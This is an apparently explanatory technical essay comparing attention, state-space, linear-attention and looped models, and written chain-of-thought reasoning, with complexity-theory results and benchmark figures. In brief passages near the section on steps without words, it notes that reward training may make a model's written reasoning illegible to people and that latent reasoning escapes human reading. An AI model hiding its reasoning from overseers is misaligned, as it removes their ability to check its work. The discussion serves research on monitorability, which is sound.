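Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (September 2026) offer a more precise explanation of these mixed results in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*. They divide in-context learning into matching each answer with its question, combining the evidence into a running estimate, and finding the earlier item that the next question refers to. They prove results for simplified attention and state-space models, then test a LLaMA-type transformer and Mamba-2.

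State-space models are better at combining evidence. In the simplest models, attention gives equal weight to everything in its window, while a state-space model gradually discounts older evidence. Over a long sequence, attention's total excess error is at least 15% larger. State-space models also need less memory when each answer arrives a fixed number of steps after its question. In one such test, the smallest transformer that performed well used 5.2 times as much memory as the smallest Mamba-2 that did.

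Attention is far better than state-space models at finding an item by its content. The width it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of items, while a state-space model in which only the first layer can select what to keep needs width roughly in proportion to the number of items. Going from 8 items to 128 multiplies the number of items by 16 but raises its base-2 logarithm only from 3 to 7. In the experiments, the transformer needed a width of between 10 and 24 over that range, while the width Mamba-2 needed rose steeply.

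This advantage comes from softmax, the step that turns attention's scores into weights that sum to one. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score, then divides each result by their total. With two scores of 8 and 2, dividing the scores themselves by their total would give the better match 80% of the weight, but softmax gives it 99.8%. When Arda and colleagues removed softmax from the transformer, its performance on this task fell far below the best possible.

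### The limit on a fixed-size state

Many architectures leave out softmax on purpose, because ordinary attention is expensive. For every token, attention stores a key, which determines what will match it, and a value, which holds its content. A later token produces a query and compares it with all the stored keys, so memory and work keep growing with the text. Linear attention drops softmax and adds every pair into one table of numbers:

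*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *k*ₜ*v*ₜᵀ

Here *k*ₜ and *v*ₜ are the current key and value, and multiplying the table by a query gives a mixture of the stored values. The table never grows, so processing the thousandth token takes no more computation than processing the first. But pairs with similar keys interfere with one another.

No model with a fixed-size state can correctly copy all strings beyond a certain length. A state of 1 million bits can take 2^1,000,000 different values. If a vocabulary has 2¹⁷ (131,072) tokens, each random token carries 17 bits, so there are 2^(17*n*) possible strings of *n* tokens. After about 58,800 tokens, 17*n* exceeds 1 million and there are more strings than states. Some different strings must then leave the model in the same state, and the model will produce the same copy for all of them.

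Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove the general result. For a state with |*S*| possible values and a vocabulary of *D* tokens, the chance of copying *L* random tokens perfectly satisfies

P(perfect copy) < |*S*| / *D*^*L*

In the example, 58,823 tokens still fit. With 58,824, the chance of copying them all correctly is below 1 in 256, and with one more it is below 1 in 33 million. Attention avoids this limit because it stores keys and values for every token. Jelassi and colleagues show that a two-layer transformer whose size grows only with the logarithm of the string length can copy random strings, though the stored keys and values still grow with the text.

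This requirement by computation applies to one task, copying long random strings after a single reading. It is much weaker evidence about what general intelligence requires. No human could repeat anything close to 58,800 random tokens after hearing them once. Ordinary text is also far easier to compress than random tokens because it has regularities.

Fixed-state models recall text better when they know in advance what to look for. Jelassi and colleagues trained models to find a short sequence in a longer one and report what followed it. When the short sequence came last, the fixed-state models did badly on strings longer than those in training, but when it came first they did perfectly, because they could ignore everything that didn't match. A system that can reread its source can always go back to it knowing the question. As Jelassi and colleagues point out, people can remember only very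 short sequences but can translate whole novels if they may look back at the text.

### Room in the state and the training to use it

In practice, fixed-state models fail well before the theoretical limit. Jelassi and colleagues gave pretrained models an invented phone book and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million weights beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, although Mamba was slightly better at predicting text in general. The larger Mamba models also failed to copy ordinary passages, even when their states potentially had room for the text. Slower learning is part of the problem too. In another test, transformers learned to copy strings of up to 300 letters from about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state model needed.

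In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) distinguished how much a layer's state can store from how well a language model uses that capacity. They trained a single layer, with a state the same size as that of one layer in their language models, to remember 4,096 random pairs. DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, recalled 3,442 of them. Yet when a DeltaNet language model with about 340 million weights had to repeat a 2,048-token passage, it predicted 56% of the tokens correctly, compared with 95.4% for a comparable transformer. At 4,096 tokens, the DeltaNet model's accuracy was about 50%, roughly the same as when it had not seen the passage first.

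Extra training on copying raised DeltaNet's score to 99.8% at 4,096 tokens without enlarging its state. The transformer scored 100% at that length but only 3% at 8,192, well beyond the lengths in its training, while DeltaNet still scored 62% at 16,384. So having access to every token through attention doesn't guarantee that a model can use them all.

Lindqvist and Orvieto suspect that ordinary text requires recall too rarely for a model to learn it well. Only 1.7% of the tokens in their sample completed a rare pair that had already appeared in the same context. They repeated some sentences later in the training text and gave more weight to predictions that benefit from distant context. With both changes, the linear models predicted the tokens that complete such pairs over long distances as well as a normally trained transformer did, but they became slightly worse at prediction in general.

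It is uncertain whether this would work at a larger scale. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with up to 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens. The best linear models matched or beat transformers on standard benchmarks, which largely test knowledge stored in the weights. But every linear model scored below the transformers of its size at finding a birth year among a few statements mixed with 500 unrelated tokens. Allen-Zhu didn't use Lindqvist and Orvieto's training changes, so the two results are compatible. A fixed state may be able to hold the needed information even though the usual training doesn't teach a model to retrieve it reliably.

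### Hybrid models

Developers increasingly combine full attention with other mechanisms. According to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), the open models Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Kimi-K3 all use full attention in only a minority of their layers. The other layers use linear attention or attend only to a window of recent tokens. These models can still handle long contexts, so a capable model doesn't need full attention in every layer.

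*Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which long-range recall depended disproportionately on the few remaining attention layers, while recurrent layers could replace most of the other attention layers with little loss. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that the linear layers also contribute to recall by constructing the query that softmax attention uses to search the context. Removing the attention layers from a finished hybrid would therefore exaggerate how much they do alone, for the same reason that removing layer normalisation from GPT-2 all at once was misleading.

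Extra memory is sometimes better used in linear layers than in attention. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) starts from a hybrid with three linear layers for every attention layer. Quadrupling the size of the linear layers' states gave better text prediction at every context length than doubling the attention layers' store of keys and values. The model with the doubled store did better only on recall, by a margin no bigger than the variation between training runs. That model also used almost twice as much memory at 64,000 tokens.

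With today's training methods, models may therefore need some full attention to recall information reliably from long texts. Lindqvist and Orvieto's results are a reason to think that better training could reduce that need.

### Changing the weights instead

A system could also adapt to a new task by training briefly on the examples that come with it, a method called test-time training. The winning entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition built on this method, so it can be part of a strong system for solving unfamiliar puzzles, but the entry's score doesn't show how much the training contributed.

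Garg and colleagues compared in-context learning with gradient descent on small problems. In one experiment, the hidden rule was a small neural network. Their transformer, with its weights fixed, did about as well using the examples in its prompt as a network with the same design as the hidden one did after training on those examples by gradient descent.

Changing a model's weights to teach it one skill can make it worse at others, a risk that reading a prompt doesn't carry. After DeltaNet's extra training on copying, its accuracy at predicting the next token of a text it hadn't already seen fell from 49.4% to 22.4%. That was a substantial training run on a single skill, and a few steps on one puzzle would presumably do less harm. Software can also discard the adjusted weights after each task, but the system then loses what it learned, just as a model does when its context window is cleared.

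The line between the two methods is thinner than it seems. DeltaNet updates its table by a rule that corrects what is already there:

*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ − *β*ₜ*k*ₜ(*k*ₜᵀ*S*ₜ₋₁ − *v*ₜᵀ)

The part in brackets is the difference between the value the table currently gives for this key and the value it should give. The rule reduces that difference by an amount that depends on *β*ₜ. The update is exactly one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with the table as the weights, so if the table counts as weights, DeltaNet is trained on every token it reads. Engineers call the table a state because it starts afresh with each text, and they call its updates in-context learning because the network's other numbers don't change.

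For this reason, the claim that adaptation must leave all the weights fixed seems to be only about where a system stores what it learns, which makes it a poor candidate for a requirement. But the results so far don't show that a system can do without ordinary in-context learning. The ARC-AGI-2 winner adjusted an already trained model, so at most it shows that changing weights can supplement what a model gets from its prompt. A better test would train a model on a task's examples, leave them out of the prompt, and compare the result with showing the model the examples in the prompt. AlphaZero comes closer to a system that adapts only through its weights, but it needs a long run of games against itself to learn each new game, while the new employee has to adapt by the next sentence.

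## Written reasoning steps

A model can have the right information in its context window and still be unable to work out what follows from it. Some problems take many steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and a transformer has only a fixed number of layers. A model gets more steps by writing intermediate results as tokens and reading them back, which is called chain of thought. Theorists have proved, assuming some standard conjectures, that a transformer of fixed depth can't solve certain problems without extra steps of some kind. This computational argument is stronger than the one for requiring any other feature of language models. It shows only that a model needs the extra steps, though people often take it to show that the steps must be in words.

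### How few steps a forward pass contains

In a forward pass, information moves from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier positions to later ones. A result that first appears in the top layer can be processed by more layers only after the model writes it as a token, which enters the bottom layer in the next forward pass.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts the longest chain of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, between one token and the next. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, the upper bound is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. A text of 131,072 tokens gives 11,662, which is 3% more than a single token gives. A longer prompt therefore adds much computation, but nearly all of it happens in parallel. Writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning,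 by contrast, multiplies the possible number of sequential operations by about 1,000.

Complexity theorists study this kind of limit with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates that each compute a simple function of bits, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with the same depth for every input length *n* and a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in *n* (such as *n*² or *n*⁵, but not 2^*n*). The gates can be AND, OR, NOT or majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. For example, the problem of deciding whether a string of bits contains more ones than zeros is in TC⁰, because a single majority gate can solve it at any length.

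A transformer that answers immediately is much like such a circuit. It processes all positions in parallel through the same number of layers for every input, and majority gates can compute the large sums in attention. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, therefore consider circuits a better yardstick for transformers than the older classification of languages by their grammars, which suits machines that work through a text in order. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from their earlier proof that every problem such a transformer can solve is in TC⁰. The proof assumes that the precision of the model's numbers grows at most logarithmically with the text's length.

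### Five objects and a long series of swaps

Suppose five objects, A to E, stand in a row, and a prompt lists pairs of positions to swap:

| Swap | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Positions 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| Positions 1 and 3 | C E B D A |
| Positions 2 and 4 | C D B E A |

If the model writes the arrangement after each swap, every step needs only the latest arrangement and the next swap. There are 120 arrangements and 10 possible swaps, so 1,200 cases cover everything, and the thousandth step is no harder than the first. (Uncorrected errors can still build up over a long series.)

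If the model doesn't write out intermediate steps, it has to work out the final arrangement from the list of swaps in one forward pass. It could save steps by merging neighbouring swaps. One group of layers would combine swaps 1 and 2 and, at the same time, swaps 3 and 4, swaps 5 and 6, and so on. The next group would merge those results in pairs. A series of 1,024 swaps would take ten rounds of merging, and a series of about a million would take 20. But the number of rounds grows with the length of the series, and the network has a fixed number of layers, so a long enough series would need more layers than it has.

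A cleverer method can track four or fewer objects in a constant number of rounds. For five, David Barrington proved in 1986 that the problem is as hard as any in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to log *n*. His theorem covers arbitrary rearrangements, but it applies to swaps too, because any rearrangement of five objects takes at most four swaps. If TC⁰ circuits could track five objects, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Theorists widely believe that they are different, though nobody has proved it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the classes do differ, a transformer of fixed depth can solve the five-object problem at every length with written steps but not without them.

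The qualifier "at every length" matters because *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* proves that a depth proportional to log *n* is enough for this kind of tracking, as it is for graph connectivity. If each round of merging took three layers, 60 layers would handle about a million swaps. So when a large model fails on a series of 50 swaps, the TC⁰ bound doesn't explain the failure. More likely, the model never learned the merging method.

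A theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu does not rely on unproved conjectures, but it depends even more on length. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) calculates that the theorem would apply to a Qwen model with 7 billion weights only if the number of tokens in the prompt had more than 10³⁴ digits.

### How many written steps are enough

Merrill and Sabharwal also worked out how a transformer's power depends on the number of steps it can write before answering:

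| Written steps | If *n* = 1,000 | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | About 10 | Only problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log *n* (the class L) |
| Proportional to *n* | About 1,000 | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, including five-object tracking |
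| Proportional to *n*² | About a million | Also whether a directed path connects two points in a graph |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Depends on the polynomial | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P) |

These differences exist only if the underlying complexity classes differ, which is conjectured but not proven. Going from no steps to a linear number adds something if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. If L ≠ NL, a logarithmic number of steps is too few for directed connectivity, one of the hardest problems in NL. If L ≠ P, it is also too few for solving systems of linear equations. If TC⁰ equals P, written steps might add nothing. The positive results also assume an idealised form of attention, which averages equally over the best-matching positions, and a slightly altered layer normalisation.

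Li and colleagues argue that a few steps barely help because a circuit can try all the possible chains in parallel and use the one the model would have written. If each token is either 0 or 1, ten tokens allow only 1,024 chains, but 1,000 tokens allow 2^1,000, which is too many to try. By this argument, a transformer that writes a logarithmic number of steps stays within TC⁰, an even tighter limit than L.

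They also prove that *T* written steps are enough to imitate any circuit with *T* gates. For example, a circuit's first gate might compute NOT of one input, and its second might compute AND of that result and another input. If the inputs are 0 and 1, the model writes 1 for the first gate, reads it back and writes 1 for the second. At each step, attention fetches the values the gate needs, and the small network after it computes the gate. Writing down a value returns it to the bottom of the network, so each forward pass computes only one gate, even if the circuit is a million gates deep.

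The construction stores the circuit's wiring in the model's positional embeddings, so each input length needs its own set of embeddings. Training may also never produce suitable weights.

Li and colleagues don't need the conjectures if the model's numbers keep the same precision however long the text is. Without written steps, such a transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates. AC⁰ circuits provably can't compute parity, whereas a transformer that writes a running result can. But this limit, too, applies only once the input is long enough.

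### One long chain against many short ones

A developer can also use more computation by running a model many times and taking the most common answer, but this doesn't get around the bound. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, consider graph connectivity and assume that TC⁰ doesn't contain all of L. A single chain of polynomial length can then solve the problem, but a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does hardly better than chance. The runs happen in parallel and the vote adds only constant depth, so the combined system is still a TC⁰ circuit.

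A simplified version makes the limits of short chains easier to see. There are two separate paths of length 20. Given one end of one path, the task is to decide which of two other endpoints lies on the same path. Each written step reveals the neighbours of one point. Nineteen steps are always enough to find the answer, but with nine or fewer, every strategy is right exactly half the time, and taking a vote over a thousand nine-step runs does not improve on that.

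Real models showed a similar pattern, even though they can look up more than one point per step. Mirtaheri and colleagues used graphs with detours to test a small transformer trained for the task and an open reasoning model with 32 billion weights. Over part of the range of chain lengths, the models needed many more runs to reach the same accuracy with a slightly shorter chain.

### Training small transformers with and without steps

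Training on written steps could also help because the steps contain more information about the right method than the answer alone. To separate this benefit from that of extra serial computation, Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch in three ways. Some learned to give only the answer. Others learned to write the intermediate results and then the answer. A third group got the same intermediate results as training targets but had to predict them in parallel from the original input, without reading any of them back.

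Only the transformers that wrote out their steps did well on rearrangements of five objects. Most of the others stayed at about 20% accuracy, which is what guessing one object out of five would give. One group had the extra information but did not write out steps, and its failure suggests that the missing serial steps were the cause.

Another task was repeated squaring, which means squaring a number repeatedly and keeping only the remainder after division by a prime. Cryptographers rely on a conjecture that no parallel method does this much faster than one squaring at a time. A single-layer transformer could do it with written steps. The results differed for adding remainders, which is easy to do in parallel. Shallow transformers in the third group did this well at moderate lengths, although writing the steps worked better on long inputs.

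The trained models therefore behaved much as the theory predicts. But a deeper network could still handle inputs of these lengths by using the merging method, so the failures also reflect which methods are easy to learn through training.

### What written steps add on ordinary benchmarks

Kurtulush tested three open models that have no built-in reasoning phase. In one condition, each model had to answer directly, with a limit of 32 tokens for most tests, 64 for competition mathematics and 256 for programming. In the other, it reasoned step by step and could write up to 2,048 tokens. Each cell below gives accuracy without and then with written reasoning, on 164 programming tasks and 800 questions from each of the other tests:

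| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 23.1% → 91.1% | 13.8% → 73.6% | 39.9% → 93.8% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 16.8% → 84.3% | 4.7% → 63.3% | 31.9% → 87.3% |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 74.1% → 78.7% | 68.8% → 71.3% | 82.0% → 84.4% |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 90.5% → 90.5% | 82.2% → 85.5% | 94.5% → 95.2% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 74.4% → 45.7% | 51.8% → 61.0% | 62.2% → 85.4% |

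The gains in mathematics are large, and memorised answers don't explain them. When Kurtulush used a version of the arithmetic test with new names and numbers, the gains were still between 60 and 65 points.

Written reasoning made little difference on the knowledge and science questions, where Kurtulush had expected the extra tokens to lower scores by adding noise without useful steps. The only clear harm was a 28.7-point drop in programming for the smallest model, and Kurtulush has no explanation for it. The 256-token limit let the models write whole functions in the "direct" condition, so the programming test compared writing code straight away with explaining it first.

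Written reasoning helped more on longer problems. On school arithmetic, the largest model's accuracy without it fell from 54.2% for one-step problems to 7.1% for those with seven or more steps, though only 14 problems were that long. With written reasoning, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 92.9%.

This pattern fits the idea that the model runs out of serial steps, but the results on one-step problems don't. Writing out the reasoning raised accuracy on those problems by nearly 44 points, although a model with 64 layers should have plenty of depth for a single calculation. Either the problems take more steps than were counted, or writing helps in other ways, perhaps because the models learned arithmetic largely from worked solutions. Written reasoning also uses more computation in total, and Kurtulush notes that the experiment can't separate the effect of the extra computation from the benefit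 of storing intermediate results.

These problems are far too short for the TC⁰ theorem to rule out a direct answer. The results on them show that small models need written steps in practice for multi-step mathematics, which is separate from what the theorem proves.

### How far models get without writing

Even two reasoning steps can be hard for a model if it doesn't write them down. Allen-Zhu tested whether models trained from scratch could give a person's birth year when this required first identifying another person. With no unrelated text in the prompt, every model scored at least 99.1% on the one-step version, but most were close to guessing on the two-step version. Only the transformers with 8 billion weights reached about 50%, and adding unrelated text removed most of their advantage.

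One cause seems to be that a model can find the intermediate fact too late. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes failures in which the first step isn't complete until a late layer, leaving too few layers for the second. In one study it covers, researchers corrected some of the errors by copying the late result back into an earlier layer and rerunning the rest of the network.

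The best recent models do much better. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, tested OpenAI models, without chain of thought, on questions that require chaining several facts. On selected questions where GPT-5.6 Sol did badly, GPT-6 Astra did well on some, moderately on others and badly on the rest.

In the LessWrong forum post *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument*, MBaert (2026) used Subramani's instructions to suppress reasoning and checked that each counted answer used no reasoning tokens. MBaert estimated each model's 50% success horizon, the task difficulty at which it succeeds half the time, usually expressed as the time a person would need. Astra's horizon was about four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times that of GPT-4.

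A looser measure also suggests that Astra can do a great deal without a separate reasoning phase. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a score of 45 on the firm's Intelligence Index with reasoning turned off, compared with a median of 7 for comparable models. But a model in this mode can still write out reasoning steps in its answer, and Astra produced 12 million tokens across the tests.

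It isn't clear how Astra manages this. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), it reportedly uses recurrent depth, in which a model applies the same layers more than once before producing a token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that the depth of computation in its frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". MBaert concludes that depth, at least as OpenAI measures it, is a poor guide to what a model can do without writing. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. Better training could also have taught Astra to use its layers more efficiently.

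Most models have gained extra serial computation by writing more tokens. Sheffield and colleagues use a measure much like the one Brown-Cohen and colleagues applied to Gemma, and find that depth per token has grown slowly in open models. None of the open models that write a chain of thought has a depth per token above 17,000.

### Steps without words

The theorems require that later steps can use earlier results, but those results don't have to be in a human language. In Li and colleagues' imitation of a circuit, the model writes only zeros and ones. But the tokens do have to carry information. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Jason Wei and colleagues in which a model wrote a row of dots instead of its reasoning and did no better than when it answered immediately.

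The results can also stay inside the network. A recurrent network that reads the swaps one at a time can update the arrangement in its internal state after each one and write nothing until the end. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the serial depth of a recurrent network can grow in proportion to the number of tokens it reads, whereas a transformer's grows only with the logarithm of that number. A transformer can also get more steps by feeding its internal numbers back in place of a token or by repeating its layers. A system with tools can run a program that does the swaps.

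Words have a practical advantage because pretraining text includes a great deal of human reasoning for a model to imitate. But a chain of thought doesn't have to stay readable to be useful. Sheffield and colleagues allow that reward training may make a model's written reasoning illegible to people while the model still uses it.

A general intelligence seems to need a way to continue a computation for as many steps as a problem takes. Long calculations, proofs and computer programs all require this, and they come up in too many fields for a general system to fail at them all. The same bound applies to any system equivalent to a constant-depth circuit of feasible size, not only to transformers. (A circuit of exponential size could avoid the steps by storing every answer.) People handle longer problems by working for longer, on paper or in their heads.

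A separate reason to want the steps in words is that people can read them to check what a model is doing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent designs for this reason. Someone could agree with that choice on safety grounds and still believe that a system that reasons without words would be just as intelligent.

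## Repeated computation inside the model

A model can take more serial steps without writing anything by rerunning some of its layers before it produces a token. Engineers call this design a looped transformer, or recurrent depth, and it is the main substitute for written reasoning.

GLM-5.4, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced in November 2026, is a fairly simple example. *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) describes how the model processes the list of numbers that represents each token. The list passes once through layers 1 to 26, then twice through layers 27 to 54, with the output of the first pass used as the input to the second. Layers 55 to 78 then turn the result into probabilities for the next token. The model stores the weights of 78 layers but carries out 106 layers of computation.

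The second pass can do different work from the first because it starts from different numbers. Suppose a user asks when the author of a book was born. The network identifies the author in layer 50, but only layer 35 could look up the birth year. An ordinary transformer has already run layer 35 by then, while a looped one runs it again with the author identified. Researchers have corrected some failures of this kind in ordinary models by copying a late result back into an earlier layer, and a loop does much the same thing for every token.

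A loop that always runs twice still has a fixed depth, though, so the TC⁰ bound on unwritten reasoning applies to it too. A looped model can escape the bound only if the number of passes grows with the length of the input, though this growth can be slow. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that depth proportional to log *n* is enough for graph connectivity and for tracking swapped objects, and their result also holds when the extra depth comes from repeating the same layers.

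### Feeding back a state instead of a token

Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", repeats the computation in another way. In ordinary generation, only the chosen token returns to the bottom layer. Coconut skips choosing a token and feeds the top layer's list of numbers directly into the bottom layer.

A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits. A list of 2,048 numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold 32,768 bits, although no network could use all of them reliably. The extra capacity helps in a search. If three roads lead out of a town, a written chain of thought has to name one and perhaps come back for the others, whereas a continuous state can hold a mixture of all three. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) cites a proof that a transformer using continuous steps can decide whether a path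 connects two points in a graph, with the number of steps proportional to the graph's size. With written steps, the number would grow with the square of the size.

Coconut is harder to train than written reasoning. With written steps, teacher forcing supplies the correct text during training, so the network can process all the steps in parallel. Coconut's continuous steps are lists of numbers whose correct values nobody knows, so it gets feedback only from the final answer. It also has to finish each step before starting the next, which makes it slow like written reasoning, but without producing readable text. According to Fan and colleagues, earlier methods of this type matched written reasoning in small models but fell behind it in models with more than a billion weights, and the gap widened with size.

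### Parallel work and random choice

Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, compare written steps with both looping and Coconut, which they group as latent thought. They represent a problem as a graph in which each node is a small calculation and arrows connect it to the results it needs. The graph's size is the number of nodes, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of calculations that must happen in order.

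A model that writes its reasoning can work through the computation graph one node at a time, so the number of steps it needs is proportional to the graph's size. A latent model can compute all the nodes at the same level together, so it needs passes in proportion to the graph's depth. For example, merging 1,024 swaps in pairs takes 1,023 merges, but these form only ten levels. In repeated squaring, each calculation depends on the one before, so size and depth are about the same and looping saves no steps.

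The difference between looping and writing out steps is clearest when the number of steps is small. A latent model whose number of passes is proportional to log *n* can solve exactly the problems in TC¹, whose circuits use the same gates as TC⁰ but can have a depth proportional to log *n*. Li and colleagues found that a model with the same number of written steps stays within TC⁰. Xu and Sato extend this to higher powers, showing that (log *n*)^*k* passes give all of TC^*k*, while (log *n*)^*k* written steps stay within TC^(*k*−1). If these classes differ, as theorists expect, looping is strictly more powerful for the same number of steps.

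The comparison favors looping in two ways. In the general construction, the latent model needs more weights as the graph grows, but the written version doesn't. Each pass of a loop also reprocesses the whole text, which takes far more arithmetic than writing one token. Xu and Sato reply that the elapsed time is similar because modern chips do that arithmetic efficiently in parallel.

Written reasoning has its own advantage because the software picks tokens at random. For example, it may be infeasible to count exactly how many ways a map can be coloured so that no two neighbouring countries match, but for some counting problems of this kind a program can get a good estimate from many random samples. Xu and Sato prove that a model with written steps can make such estimates in cases where latent reasoning without randomness can't, and that it can sample from some distributions that such latent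 reasoning can't.

That advantage comes from random choice, not from words. A latent method can also make random choices. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called LLoCoT that refines 64 lists of numbers together over two passes, draws the final lists from a probability distribution and then writes its answer.

### Can loops match written steps in practice?

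Fan and colleagues built LOTUS, a looped system, from a Llama model with 3 billion weights. It places a fixed number of blank positions between the question and the answer, and runs the whole network over them several times. During training, each blank position learns to predict the corresponding token in a correct written solution. In use, the model writes only the answer. On GSM8K, a school arithmetic test where written reasoning helps a lot, LOTUS scored within a point of the same model trained to write its steps. Its reasoning stage took between a half and a seventh as long as writing the steps, depending on how wordy they were.

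LOTUS is good evidence that a small language model can do this kind of arithmetic without writing out the steps. But it learned from written solutions, and removing that part of the training made it perform worse. When Fan and colleagues converted its internal states into tokens, they recovered most of the steps of the correct solution, so the network seems to have kept something close to the written method. The number of blank positions is also fixed in advance to suit the training problems, whereas a written chain can continue when a problem is longer.

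LLoCoT's result is weak evidence for repeated computation. Starting from a model with 1.7 billion weights, Grau García and colleagues report an average of 63.6% on four coding tests, against 63.2% for the same model trained to write its reasoning. Training on answers alone already gave 62.7%, so written reasoning barely helped on these tests, and matching it proves little. More passes didn't help much either. In a simpler version of the system, the average peaked at 63.2% with three passes and fell to 61.2% with six.

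### Small networks that solve puzzles

Some much smaller systems reason without writing out steps and have never learned any language. Wang and colleagues introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in 2025. It has 27 million weights and two parts, one that updates its state slowly and one that updates quickly. After training from scratch on about 1,000 examples, it scored 40% on ARC-AGI-1, the first set of ARC grid puzzles, and 5% on ARC-AGI-2. Later that year, Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced the two parts with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It has 7 million weights and scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

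These scores were higher than those of many large language models at the time, and HRM's design, which its makers based on the brain, got much of the credit. ARC Prize then tested HRM on hidden puzzles, where it scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. It also found a different explanation for HRM's performance. Replacing the two-speed design with an ordinary transformer of the same size changed the results by only a few points, but an outer loop that feeds the network's attempted answer back in for revision had a large effect. Going from no revisions to one added 13 percentage points, and the loop mattered more during training than during use.

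*Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) presents Attractor Models, which make a first guess and then refine it until it stops changing. After training, the refinement could be removed with little loss in performance, because the first guess had moved close to the final answer. Repetition therefore seems to work partly by teaching a network what a single pass should produce.

The figure of 1,000 examples also needs explaining, because HRM's training data for ARC included the worked examples from the puzzles it was tested on, along with many rotated and recoloured copies. ARC Prize found that HRM scored 31% when trained on those puzzles alone, compared with 41% when trained on the full data. Most of the score therefore came from training on each puzzle rather than from a general skill learned elsewhere. When HRM solves a puzzle, it receives a label that identifies the puzzle instead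 of the worked examples, so it has to train on a puzzle before it can attempt it.

Small networks that repeat their computation can solve some hard puzzles, but they are far from general intelligence. An Attractor Model with 27 million weights solved 91.4% of a set of very hard Sudokus and 93.1% of a set of hard mazes, while several language models, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, solved none. But those language models were older and hadn't trained on the same 1,000 examples. Solving Sudokus also doesn't require general intelligence, since a short conventional program can solve any of them by trying digits and backtracking. The small networks need a fixed grid, a single type of task and a definite right answer, and they can't use facts about the world or follow instructions.

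They do show that hard multi-step puzzles can be solved without written reasoning. Whether the same approach would work for a general system depends on how well it scales, and the early signs were poor. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad report that HRM-like networks can get worse, or fail altogether, when made larger. Their own design improved with size, up to 770 million weights in language modelling.

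### Looped models in 2026

By late 2026, companies were using loops in general-purpose language models. The evidence for each is of a different quality.

| Model | What repeats | Status | Still writes reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Mini (Thinking Machines) | 12 of 24 layers run three times | Confirmed by the developer; weights public | Yes |
| GLM-5.4 (Z.ai) | 28 of 78 layers run twice | Confirmed by the developer; weights not yet public | Yes |
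| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Unknown | Press report; OpenAI has described only the total depth | Yes |

The most direct measurement of what loops add comes from a research version of Inkling 2 Mini, released by its makers, in which the number of passes can vary. *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (Thinking Machines, 2026) reports that this version's 50% success horizon without written reasoning rose from 16 seconds of human work to 37 when the number of passes increased from one to three. Its score on a test of serial reasoning kept improving up to ten passes, twice as many as in its training. Its scores on tests of factual knowledge didn't improve, which makes sense, since running a layer again doesn't give it room for more facts.

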